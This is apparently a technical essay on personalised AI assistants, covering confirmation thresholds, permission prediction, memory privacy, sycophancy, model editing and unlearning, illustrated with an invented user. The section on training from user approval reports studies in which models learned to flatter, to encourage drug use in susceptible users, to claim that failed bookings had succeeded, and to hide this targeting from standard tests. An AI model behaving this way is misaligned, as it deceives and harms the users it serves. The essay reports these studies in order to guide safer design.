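Every confirmation costs Marta some attention. If p is the probability that she would refuse an action, L the loss from doing it anyway, and c the cost of interrupting her, then asking is worthwhile when

```
p × L > c
```

Suppose Marta would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption. If she would refuse 1% of lunch orders at 12 euros, the expected loss is 12 cents and the assistant should order without asking. If she would refuse 5% of purchases at 130 euros, the expected loss is 6.50 euros and it should ask. The numbers are invented, but they show why a threshold works better than asking her to confirm every purchase. If the assistant asks too often, Marta may also start pressing "confirm" without reading.

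Some evidence supports asking for approval selectively. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, summarise an experiment in which an agent posted messages for people in a group chat. Asking for approval of only sensitive messages, rather than every message, raised users' trust and their sense of control over their personal information. In another experiment, approving every action made the work feel harder and didn't increase trust.

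Li and colleagues tested whether agents can learn how each user wants to be consulted. They simulated four users based on characters from American television comedies, with names and places changed. Each user had 14 preferences about how the agent should help, such as whether it may act before getting approval, whether it may contact the user unprompted, and how it should ask for missing details. Each preference had separate settings for work and personal life.

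The agent worked with each user for 99 sessions covering four simulated months. It had to learn from the user's reactions, such as an objection after it sent a text without checking. Five settings per user changed during the sessions, each after one of the agent's actions had an unwanted consequence. In the final tests, the agent had to choose the right setting for a new task. The table shows results averaged over four models: GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

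| What the agent had | Correct setting | Correct for both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieval of past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS, another memory system | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| A summary file, always in the prompt | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
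| The correct setting, stated in the prompt | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would give 45.2% in the first column, so the three retrieval systems learned almost nothing useful. In a sample of final tests, they supplied an applicable preference about how to assist the user in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the summary file. A request to send an email doesn't resemble an old complaint about a text message, so the search returned earlier tasks instead. The system with the summary file didn't need to search, but it often applied a work preference to personal matters or the reverse. The tests covered only four users, all based on fictional people, so the exact rates may not hold for real users.

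In the last row, the prompt stated the setting and the models chose almost perfectly. This suggests that the system should store such preferences as explicit settings for each context instead of relying on search to find them. Software can then enforce the settings that concern actions. In one session, a user wanted the agent to handle routine changes alone but to get approval before contacting anyone. The agent chose that setting, and the software let it add art classes to the calendar but held the enrolment email until the user agreed. However, the software could not check whether the agent had chosen the right setting, so if the agent had chosen full autonomy, the email would have been sent without approval.

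### Learning permissions from past decisions

A system could predict Marta's answer instead of asking her. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) with 203 people who imagined training a future assistant. For each piece of data a task might use, participants chose between always sharing it, sharing it this time, refusing this time and never sharing it. OpenAI's o3-mini model then predicted their decisions from their earlier answers, some personal details and the choices of similar participants.

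The model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the user and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier tasks. About 69% of the decisions in the data were permissions, so a system that always predicted permission would have scored higher than the model did without earlier answers.

The model granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused permanently. When it acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, leaving the user to decide the rest. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. For data that the task needed, participants gave those answers less than half the time, and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well the model recognises when someone wants to be asked.

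Past decisions are an imperfect guide even to what users want. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time, and a model trained on such choices will learn to overshare. Their decisions also varied by subject, with "always share" chosen for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, concludes that permissions should depend on the user and the situation rather than on one global default.

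A safer use of such predictions is to propose rules. After Marta has let the travel tool see her calendar five times, the system can ask whether she wants to allow it permanently. It then enforces her answer rather than the prediction.

### Which memories a task may use

A gate can also check what reaches the model. If software removes a record before building the prompt, the model can't use that record, whereas an instruction to ignore it may fail. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in one memory system.

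| Rule in *Reglos* | How it works | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Don't repeat passport numbers, addresses or other identifiers | An instruction in the prompt | Advisory |
| Don't rely on anything the user asked to forget | An instruction and a list of those requests in the prompt; software also marks the facts as expired | Mostly advisory |
| Hide passwords, keys and card numbers | Software masks them before a model reads the text | Enforced for the secrets it detects |
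| Use no memory if the best match leads to a request to forget, or is only about another person | Software leaves the memory out of the prompt | Enforced, but labels written by a model help decide when it applies |
| Avoid replies based on forgotten facts or another person's details | A model checks candidate replies, and software adds a warning to the prompt | Advisory |

Yang and colleagues tested these rules on PersonaMem-v2, where the model chooses among four replies. Adding only the written instructions to other systems raised accuracy by three to six points. One of them, EverOS, reached 58.9%, while the full *Reglos* reached 67.7%, both with Qwen3.8-27B. On a smaller set of questions, *Reglos* scored 69.6%. It scored 65.9% without the rule that withholds memory and 63.4% without the check on replies.

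The check on replies contributed more than the enforced rule, so an advisory rule can be well worth having. But the check needs candidate replies to compare, which the benchmark supplies. An ordinary assistant would first have to write several drafts. Even the full system scored only 78.1% on questions about forgotten facts, so it would be safer to keep Marta's health details out of memory altogether.

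### What may be stored or sent elsewhere

Many assistants run partly on the user's device and partly on a company's servers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, place a check between the two:

1. A small model on the device finds sensitive passages and gives each a type and a level.
2. Software replaces those passages with labelled placeholders, such as EMAIL_1, and keeps the originals in a database on the device.
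3. The server answers and builds its memory using the placeholders.
4. The device puts the original values back before the user reads the answer.

The levels rise with the possible harm, from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. Level 1 covers harmless tastes and habits, which the system leaves readable. Level 2 covers information that could identify a person, such as a name or an address, and level 3 covers information whose exposure could cause serious harm, such as medical and financial records. The user chooses the level at which masking begins. Masking made the memory systems Chen and colleagues tested at most 1.6% less useful, because a placeholder still shows what kind of information is missing.

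The replacement is enforced, since the server never receives the original text. But a model has to find the sensitive passages, and any it misses go to the server unchanged. Masking can also hide information that the task needs. If the server is told only that Marta has a medical condition, it can't leave peanuts out of her dinner. The device would have to check the ingredients itself, or Marta would have to let it send the allergy to the server.

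*MemPrivacy* wouldn't satisfy Marta's ban on storing health details either, because the originals stay on her device. The ban needs a rule for writing to memory that blocks any record labelled as health information unless it concerns the peanut allergy, and holds any record without a label. The rule must also cover summaries, or a blood test could still enter her profile through a summary of last week's conversations.

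### Preferences that rules can't express

Runtime policies work best for preferences that a user can state, that software can check, and that have serious consequences if violated. Marta's purchase limit meets all three conditions, but her email style meets none of them well. Software could enforce a maximum length for her answers, but cutting a text after 100 words doesn't make it a good short answer. A verifier can at least choose the best of several drafts.

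*Why Bother Me Again?* shows this limit. Even when the agents knew and chose the right setting, five settings were still hard to carry out, including brief replies, hidden reasoning and offering a single option. Agents followed these five in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the other settings. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section called "Why that day:" with three reasons. Software can remove a separate reasoning field, but it can't reliably find reasons inside the answer.

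### Old rules and higher limits

A rule stays in force even after the reason for it has gone. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Suppose Marta lets the assistant buy train tickets without asking during a project in Hamburg. If the permission has no end date, it will still apply a year later. Permissions should therefore expire by default, since an outdated one can cost her money. Restrictions should stay until she lifts them, because the assistant will usually just ask her an unnecessary question if one is out of date.

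Marta's rules also operate within limits set by the company that provides the assistant. The gate should evaluate both sets of rules and apply the stricter result:

```
permit  <  ask  <  block
result(a)  =  the stricter of  G_provider(a)  and  G_u(a)
```

A user's rule can narrow what the provider permits but not widen it. If the provider requires confirmation above 500 euros, Marta can lower the threshold to 100, but she can't raise it to 1,000, so an order for 700 euros would still need her confirmation. No memory record, profile line or adapter should be able to loosen the provider's rules or the user's.

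## Changing the weights that all users share

Any change to the shared weights θ applies to everyone who uses the assistant, as do the provider's limits. Shared weights are therefore well suited to abilities that help every user, such as recognising implied preferences, but poorly suited to storing facts about one person.

### Why facts about one person don't fit

A model with weights θ computes P(y | x; θ), so it can treat two users differently only if their prompts x differ. Suppose 70% of users want a short answer to some question and 30% want a long one. If a developer trains θ on the answers users like, and nothing in the prompts identifies the users, the probability of a short answer moves towards 70%. Marta, who always wants a short answer, then gets a long one about 30% of the time. Adding her name to the prompt would let the model learn her preference, but software could just as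 easily add "wants short answers", which needs no training.

Personal facts in θ can also leak. If the model learns about Marta's allergy during training, it might reveal the allergy when answering a stranger's question. Correcting these facts is also slower than correcting a memory record, which Marta can do in seconds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or one about every ten weeks. Removing what a model has learned about one person is also harder than adding something new.

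A skill such as asking about an unclear instruction has none of these problems. Examples from one user help the model with every other user, the skill requires no personal facts, and it doesn't become outdated when Marta changes her mind. Zhou and colleagues compare external memory to a shopping list, which replaces recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it. But the model's ability to recognise that a record about hay fever matters to a picnic still comes from θ.

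| Skill for the shared weights | What stays outside them | Evidence that models still lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an implied preference | Marta's message about the nursery run | Poor comprehension explained just over half of the Mem0 failures that Feng and colleagues traced |
| Judging whether a stored fact is relevant | Her record about meetings | In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often preferred answers written without their memories |
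| Asking when unsure | Her answer to the question | All four models that Li, Yao and Zheng tested missed cases that called for a question |
| Following a stated rule | The rule "keep replies brief" | Agents often failed to carry out settings such as brief replies, even when they had chosen them correctly |

### When people want their memories used

The second skill in the table is hard to train because somebody has to decide when a memory improves an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people decide this for memories about themselves. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account to list their preferences and 100 recent requests, then added events from the past month. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with retrieved memories and one without, and the participant compared them.

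The table shows the 821 judgements that remained after quality checks. The rows for individual models use the middle instruction.

| Instruction or model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
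| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |

Pushing the models to personalise made their answers less popular. Results varied more between models than between instructions, which suggests that much of the skill at personalising depends on how a model was trained. The researchers selected pairs in which memories changed the answer substantially, so the percentages don't describe ordinary requests, where a memory may make little difference.

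They then trained a small reward model to predict the choices:

```
P(user prefers the answer with memories)  =  σ( b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_12·x_12 )
```

Each x compares the two answers on one feature, and training sets the weights w and the constant b, which are the same for all users. A language model proposed the features after reading judged pairs. In one run, three features were about memory and nine were about quality and form. One of the memory features was whether the answer assumed more about the user than the request established. For training and testing, the researchers kept only the 291 pairs in which a participant found one answer much better, because participants repeated those choices more consistently three days later.

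The reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by participants absent from its training data. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, predicted 58.1% correctly, and always making the most common choice would score 55.0%. The reward model's lead over that baseline is smaller for two of the generators. It scores 75.0% on Gemini's answers, compared with 70.6% for the baseline, and 82.2% on Claude's, compared with 75.6%.

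The judges' errors matter more for anyone who trains θ. GPT-5.2 chose the answer with memories in 67.2% of comparisons and a standard reward model in 81.1%, but the participants chose it in only 45.0%. A developer who used either judge as the reward would teach the model to bring up memories that people don't want to see.

The new reward model has a different flaw. Its two largest weights are for extra headings and greater length, though it also rewards relevant memories and well-supported assumptions. If a developer trained θ on its scores, everyone's answers might grow longer, including Marta's. The researchers haven't yet trained an assistant with it, and a developer who does should first remove or fix the features that concern form.

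### Memories that make a model agree

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a relevant memory. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a user who works for an electric-car company claims that electric cars produce zero emissions "in all cases" and asks whether everyone should switch immediately. The user's job may be relevant, but it doesn't give the model a reason to accept the false claim. Accepting it to agree with the user would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy.

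In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how memory affects a model's tendency to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs. They generated conversations for 598 questions in which a simulated user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or right and wrong. A model then answered each question with either the conversation in its prompt or the records a memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

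| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Records from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Records from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Records from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the mistaken belief when it saw the whole conversation, so changing θ may not be the best repair here. The memory systems tended to save the user's claim without the assistant's objection. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's records with summaries covering both speakers, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly. Warning the model that memories may contain misconceptions cut the rate only to 26.5%. But the summaries could not resolve contradictions between old and new conversations, so they might work less well over months.

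Real users' histories can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts described on Reddit, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. With the profile, advice that found no fault with the person asking increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so a model can be given a profile without becoming more agreeable. The study doesn't establish whether training made the difference.

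### Editing a preference into the weights

Model editing changes a small part of a network so that it gives a new answer to one kind of question. Researchers developed it for facts. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) apply it to preferences. They write a preference as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "my hobby", "is" and "cycling". To make the edit work for different wordings, they group the subject and the answer each with their own synonyms, such as "pastime" for "hobby" and "biking" for "cycling". Groups of three worked nearly as well as groups of nine.

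ROME, one of the editing methods they tested, finds a layer that strongly affects the answer and changes one matrix W in it. Let k be the matrix's input for "my hobby" and v the output that leads to "cycling". A simplified version of the edit, without ROME's extra protection for common inputs, is

```
W′  =  W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)
```

The new matrix maps k to exactly v. For any other input m, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times kᵀm / kᵀk. If that ratio is zero, the output doesn't change, and if it is 0.5, the output shifts half as much as for k. An edit therefore stays local only if the model represents other questions very differently from the edited one.

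The experiments used open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models given a preference once, at the start of a conversation, acknowledged it in fewer than 20% of answers by the eighth turn, while edited models still did so reliably after ten turns. This comparison favours editing, because Huang and colleagues didn't test retrieval, and a memory system would put the preference back into the prompt at every turn. Each edit took about 2 seconds with ROME, compared with 13.6 seconds for training a LoRA. FT-M, a light form of fine-tuning, took 0.2 seconds and handled reworded questions better than ROME.

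Averaged over five edits, ROME barely changed Llama-3-8B's score on mathematics problems, which went from 62.0% to 61.5%. Such tests don't measure the effect on other users. "What's my hobby?" is the same prompt whoever asks it, so a shared model edited to store Marta's hobby would output "cycling" for every user who asked. To avoid this, a service would need separate edits for each user, which amount to small personal adapters.

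In *PersonaEdit*, Huang, Chen and Yen (2026) made separate edits for 30 people who had answered many opinion surveys. Many edits can interfere with one another, so they grouped questions that the model represents similarly and edited in about 200 representative answers per person. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a person's other answers. The text consisted of three similar past answers and basic demographic details.

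| Model | Without text about the user | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 33.4% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, edited | 44.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4, unedited | 37.6% | 51.5% |

On the small model, editing worked about as well as text, and using both worked better than either alone. But a stronger model with text alone did best.

The edits also affect other answers in ways that are hard to predict. For ten people, the researchers edited 120 answers on a single topic into the model. Accuracy on other questions about that topic rose for three people, fell for four and stayed the same for three, with changes ranging from −12 to +23 points. Accuracy on unrelated topics rose for nine of the ten. In a separate test, the average score on general language and knowledge tasks barely changed after editing. A model can therefore pass the usual tests of locality even though its answers on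 unedited subjects have changed.

### Training on users' approval

Developers could use feedback from users, such as thumbs-up ratings, to train θ in the general skills. This feedback is free and comes from the people the assistant serves. But it measures how much they like an answer when they read it, and an answer they like may still be bad for them.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI says it trains models with several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

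As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval.

| Weight of approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.92 | 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 + 0.28 = 1.08 | 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13 |

The main signal still prefers honesty at the higher weight, but training now rewards flattery.

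The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Within days, OpenAI changed the system prompt and then restored the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and acknowledges that one default can't suit them all.

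In *30th April 2025*, a post on his technology blog, Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025* he welcomed the fuller account and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Even the fuller account gives no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell which change did the most damage. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy, but the later experiments by Bensal and colleagues and Jain and colleagues provide some.

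In a similar experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot answers would get a heart from users. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers used the reward model to train Llama 3 70B, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. Training heavily for hearts also taught the model to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

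Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious harm. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot described urges, such as to take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

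Next, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, with background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, because those tests contained few of the cues that led the model to give harmful advice.

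The remedies tested were unreliable. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The simulated users were designed to reward harmful answers, so the experiments don't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn to target them. Neither OpenAI nor Han and colleagues report that their models targeted particular users, but they report population averages, which could easily miss such targeting.

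The model found susceptible users by noticing what people imply about themselves, one of the skills worth training into θ. A developer who trains this skill should therefore reward correct answers, or judgements users make after seeing the consequences, rather than immediate approval. Moving the training into personal adapters wouldn't solve the problem, and Williams and colleagues expect parameters trained for each user to make it worse.

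### Speed, prompt length and style

There is still a good case for storing more in trained parameters. Text in the prompt takes time to process with every request and can't fully describe a style like Marta's, and trained parameters avoid both problems. *PersonaEdit* argues for editing partly because prompts have to repeat the user's information each time.

That cost can be small. Running GPT-5.4 on the study's roughly 22,000 test questions cost $57.58, or at most about a quarter of a cent per question, although long histories would cost more. The speed and style arguments also favour a personal adapter over a change to θ, since an adapter can learn how Marta signs off without changing anyone else's sign-off. The shared weights can instead learn the general skill of imitating a writer from a few samples. If they learn it well enough, ten of Marta's emails in the prompt could replace her adapter,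 and she could remove any of them at any time.

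## Inspecting, correcting and deleting what was learned

If Marta removes an email from the prompt, the model stops reading it. But her profile may still contain a summary of it, and her adapter may have trained on it. Four tests show how far a store lets her inspect and undo what it has learned:

1. **Read:** she can see what the store holds about her.
2. **Trace:** she can find out which item influenced a particular answer or action.
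3. **Correct:** she can change one item and leave the others as they are.
4. **Remove:** she can delete one item together with everything the system derived from it.

The table assumes a product that displays its text and settings to the user.

| Store | Read | Trace | Correct one item | Remove one item and its derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Yes | In part; logs show which records entered the prompt | Yes | Only if the system knows what it derived from the record |
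| User profile | Yes | Hardly; the same text precedes every answer | Yes, though the next rewrite may undo it | Only if the system also removes the evidence behind the line |
| Personal adapter | No | Only the effect of the whole adapter | No, except by retraining | Retrain without the item |
| Verifier | If its criteria are text | If it logs a score for each criterion | If its criteria are text | Edit the text, or retrain the scorer |
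| Runtime policy | Yes | Yes; the log names the rule | Yes | Delete the rule; completed actions remain |
| Shared weights | No | No | Not reliably | Not reliably, short of retraining |

Tracing an answer to a stored preference is difficult even when the preferences are stored as text. A log can show that a record was in the prompt, but the record may not have affected the answer. To check, a developer can run the request several times with the record and several times without it, then compare the answers. One run of each is too few, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt is the same.

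### One health fact in several places

Marta has banned health details other than her allergy. Suppose that the filter misses this message on 2 May: "I have coeliac disease, so no bread on Friday." People with this disease can't eat gluten, a protein in wheat. Over the next month, the system derives several things from the message:

```
message 12, session 58:  "I have coeliac disease, so no bread on Friday"
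  record 305:            has coeliac disease
    profile version 41:  eats gluten-free
    rule food-3:         block food orders that contain wheat
  email to a caterer:    mentions the diagnosis
    adapter version 6:   trained on the email
```

If Marta deletes record 305, everything else on this list remains. The profile still puts "eats gluten-free" into every prompt, the rule still blocks orders, and the adapter still makes the words of the email more probable. Searching the stores for "coeliac" would miss the profile line and the rule, although anyone who read them could guess the diagnosis.

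To find such copies, the system needs lineage, a record of which summaries, adapters or rules it derived from which piece of user data. It has to write this down when it creates each item, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later. An entry should include:

- the new item and its version
- every source it came from
- the operation and the model that produced it
- the places that received a copy, including backups and outside services.

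The entry should refer to sources by number. If it quoted them, the lineage log would become one more copy of the diagnosis.

When Marta deletes the message, software can follow the links and delete any item that has no other source. An item with several sources needs rebuilding. If profile version 41 draws on 30 records, deleting it would lose what the other 29 contributed, so the system should write a new profile from those 29. It must not start from version 41, or the gluten-free line may survive the rewrite. It also has to repeat the deletion whenever it restores a backup.

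The wheat rule, however, still protects Marta, so the system should ask her whether to keep it. The system cannot change or delete the caterer's copy of the email.

Corrections need lineage links too. If Marta edits record 218 to add a second exception to her afternoon meetings, the links show that any profile line based on that record is out of date.

### No longer used, or no longer there

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a survey of 180 sources, distinguishes an agent that has stopped using a fact from one in which no influence of the fact remains. Its example of the first is *Reglos*, which tells the model not to rely on retracted facts. The tests of *Reglos* measured the model's answers, so they don't show whether summaries, backups or weights still contain the fact.

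The survey reports results from AfterDeleteBench, a benchmark that uses 200 pairs of synthetic profiles and a fixed Qwen model. The benchmark measures how often a deleted fact can be reconstructed, how often the system saves it again, and how often it becomes active in a later task.

| Treatment | Reconstructed | Saved again | Active later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the source record | 73.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |
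| Also block the exact text from being saved | 73.5% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Remove or rebuild everything derived from it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory that never contained the fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the exact text stopped the system from saving the fact again, but the fact stayed active through other routes. Removing or rebuilding the items derived from it worked completely, but the benchmark supplied a full record of which items those were, which few real systems would have.

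In one of their own experiments, Lin and colleagues built 24 small memories with A-MEM, which links related notes, and deleted one fact from each. After five unrelated additions, they checked whether the deleted fact and another fact could still be found.

| Treatment | Deleted fact found | Other fact found |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the source record only | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Delete everything linked to it | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
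| Build the memory again without the fact | 0 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Following every link deleted all five original records, including four that Marta would have wanted to keep in the same position. In another test with four histories, deleting only the source left the fact recoverable every time, while following the links erased all 12 original records. The two tests differed in how often a fact survived the deletion of its source, but in both, rebuilding removed the fact and preserved far more of the rest than following the links did.

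Incomplete lineage makes deletion less thorough. The researchers discarded half of the recorded links from eight memories. When the missing links were scattered at random, a search missed 36.9% of the derived items. When they were consecutive, as they might be after a logging failure, it missed 79.0%. Some of the missed items might never affect an answer.

A developer can also limit in advance how much a learned store reveals. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that changing one example has a bounded effect on any result:

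```
P(result | data)  ≤  e^ε · P(result | data with one example changed)  +  δ
```

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If one fact affects k examples, the general guarantee weakens from ε to kε, so protecting the whole fact takes more noise. Lin and colleagues tested this with small classifiers trained on individual users' preferences. At ε = 16, widening the protection from one label to 16 cut accuracy from 79.1% to 57.2% for synthetic users and from 55.6% to 50.2% for real film ratings, where guessing scores 50%. Even that guarantee is weak, since e^16 is about 8.9 million. For one user's small dataset, differential privacy may leave hardly any personalisation.

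### Deleting a user's whole folder

A cleaner design keeps everything learned about a user in one place. In Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), *Separable Expert Architecture*, each user has a folder of about 2 to 5 MB with three parts:

- a LoRA of rank 4, trained on the user's preferences
- a routing bias, which shifts the choice among four shared expert adapters (security, code, data and general) towards the user's usual subjects
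- steering vectors, which adjust style at three of the model's layers.

The base model and the expert adapters never train on the user's data, so without the folder, the system computes exactly what it would for a new user.

Schneider and colleagues tested this with four synthetic users on Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They did not delete the folder for the test but left it unloaded. They then generated answers to general prompts and compared the word frequencies with those in saved answers from the unpersonalised system. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

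```
D(p ‖ q)  =  Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )
pass if   D  ≤  max( 2 × normal variation between answers, 0.15 )
```

Normal variation was about 0.15, and the limit was twice that, about 0.30. Phi passed 81.9% of 476 comparisons and Llama passed 89.2% of 490. If the limit had equaled the normal variation, Phi would have passed 23.9% and Llama 16.7%. With a limit of three times the normal variation, Phi would have passed 97.1% and Llama 99.4%.

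These rates are weak evidence about deletion. The same weights produced both sets of answers, so the failures presumably come from random sampling, as Schneider and colleagues also conclude. The test could detect a folder loaded by mistake, but only if loading it changed the word frequencies enough, and the paper gives no divergence for that case. The argument for complete deletion therefore depends on the design, and Schneider and colleagues describe the measurement as a sanity check.

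The design covers only the folder, so Marta's original messages, backups and any training pairs stored elsewhere must be deleted separately. A developer may want to keep the training pairs, because changing the base model requires training a new adapter. A thief who copied the folder could load it into another copy of the same open model.

### Removing one preference from an adapter

Deleting a whole adapter is easy because the base model never changed. Removing one email's influence from it is much harder because each training step starts from parameters that earlier emails have already changed.

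Suppose an adapter had one parameter, which starts at 0, and each email moved it halfway towards a target. The first email's target is 4, so it moves the parameter to 2. The second email's target is 2, so it changes nothing. Subtracting the first email's contribution would return the parameter to 0, but training on the second email alone would have moved it to 1. A real adapter has millions of parameters and many training steps, so nobody can simply subtract one email's effect.

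Retraining without the email guarantees the right result, and is often practical for a small personal adapter. Retraining the shared weights takes far too much compute, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model to resemble one that never saw the data.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, examined how to verify such methods. They trained LoRAs for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 documents, then tried to remove 200 of the documents. A common test scores each document for signs that the model was trained on it, then checks whether the scores separate deleted documents from unseen ones. The result, called AUC, is 0.5 if the scores don't separate the two groups and approaches 0 or 1 if they do.

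The test can fail even when the deletion is perfect. Gulati and Wunder retrained the models from scratch without the 200 documents. With scientific abstracts, the AUC was about 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. With books, it was 0.122 for Llama and 0.257 for Qwen, apparently because the unseen books were of a different kind from the deleted ones. When they compared Qwen's deleted books with unseen books from the same collection, the AUC rose to 0.523.

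A model can also pass the test because it is damaged. For the abstracts, Gulati and Wunder varied the strength of a method that pushes the model away from deleted documents while training it on the rest. Four of the seven settings brought the average AUC close to 0.5, but they also raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) on the retained documents by a factor of between 12.7 and 49 million. An acceptable method had to remove the signs of deleted documents, leave the others mostly unaffected and raise perplexity by no more than 10%. On the abstracts with Llama, no tested setting of three unlearning methods met all the conditions, while full retraining met them in all three runs.

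The study covers small models and particular settings, so it doesn't show that approximate unlearning always fails. Still, it gives a developer a reason to retrain Marta's adapter when she withdraws an email. The developer should also delete the old adapter, because Lin and colleagues cite evidence that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning can infer more about its training data than someone who can query only the original.

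### When deleted influence returns

Even retraining fails to remove the influence of deleted data if the remaining data already contains it. In *When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026), five simulated robots trained a shared model, used it to carry out tasks and added their successful attempts to the training data. After five rounds, the researchers deleted some of the data and followed the robots for eight more rounds, measuring how often the model still reproduced the deleted behaviour as a share of the rate before deletion.

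| What they deleted | Retrained on the remaining data | Never exposed to the deleted data or its effects |
|---|---|---|
| All examples of one task | 100% | 0% |
| One robot's data | 80.2% | 16.0% |
| Selected individual attempts | 93.1% | 62.3% |

The figures are for MiniVLA, a one-billion-parameter model. The result is clearest where a whole task was deleted, because later attempts at other tasks were evidently enough to restore the deleted behaviour. The last row is weaker evidence that deleted attempts regain their influence, since a model that never saw them reproduced much of the behaviour anyway.

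Ding and colleagues reduced the figure for a whole task to zero by adding further unlearning and excluding suspect data from later training. However, their score was close to chance at identifying affected examples. The exclusion worked because it discarded almost all the data collected after the deleted data entered training.

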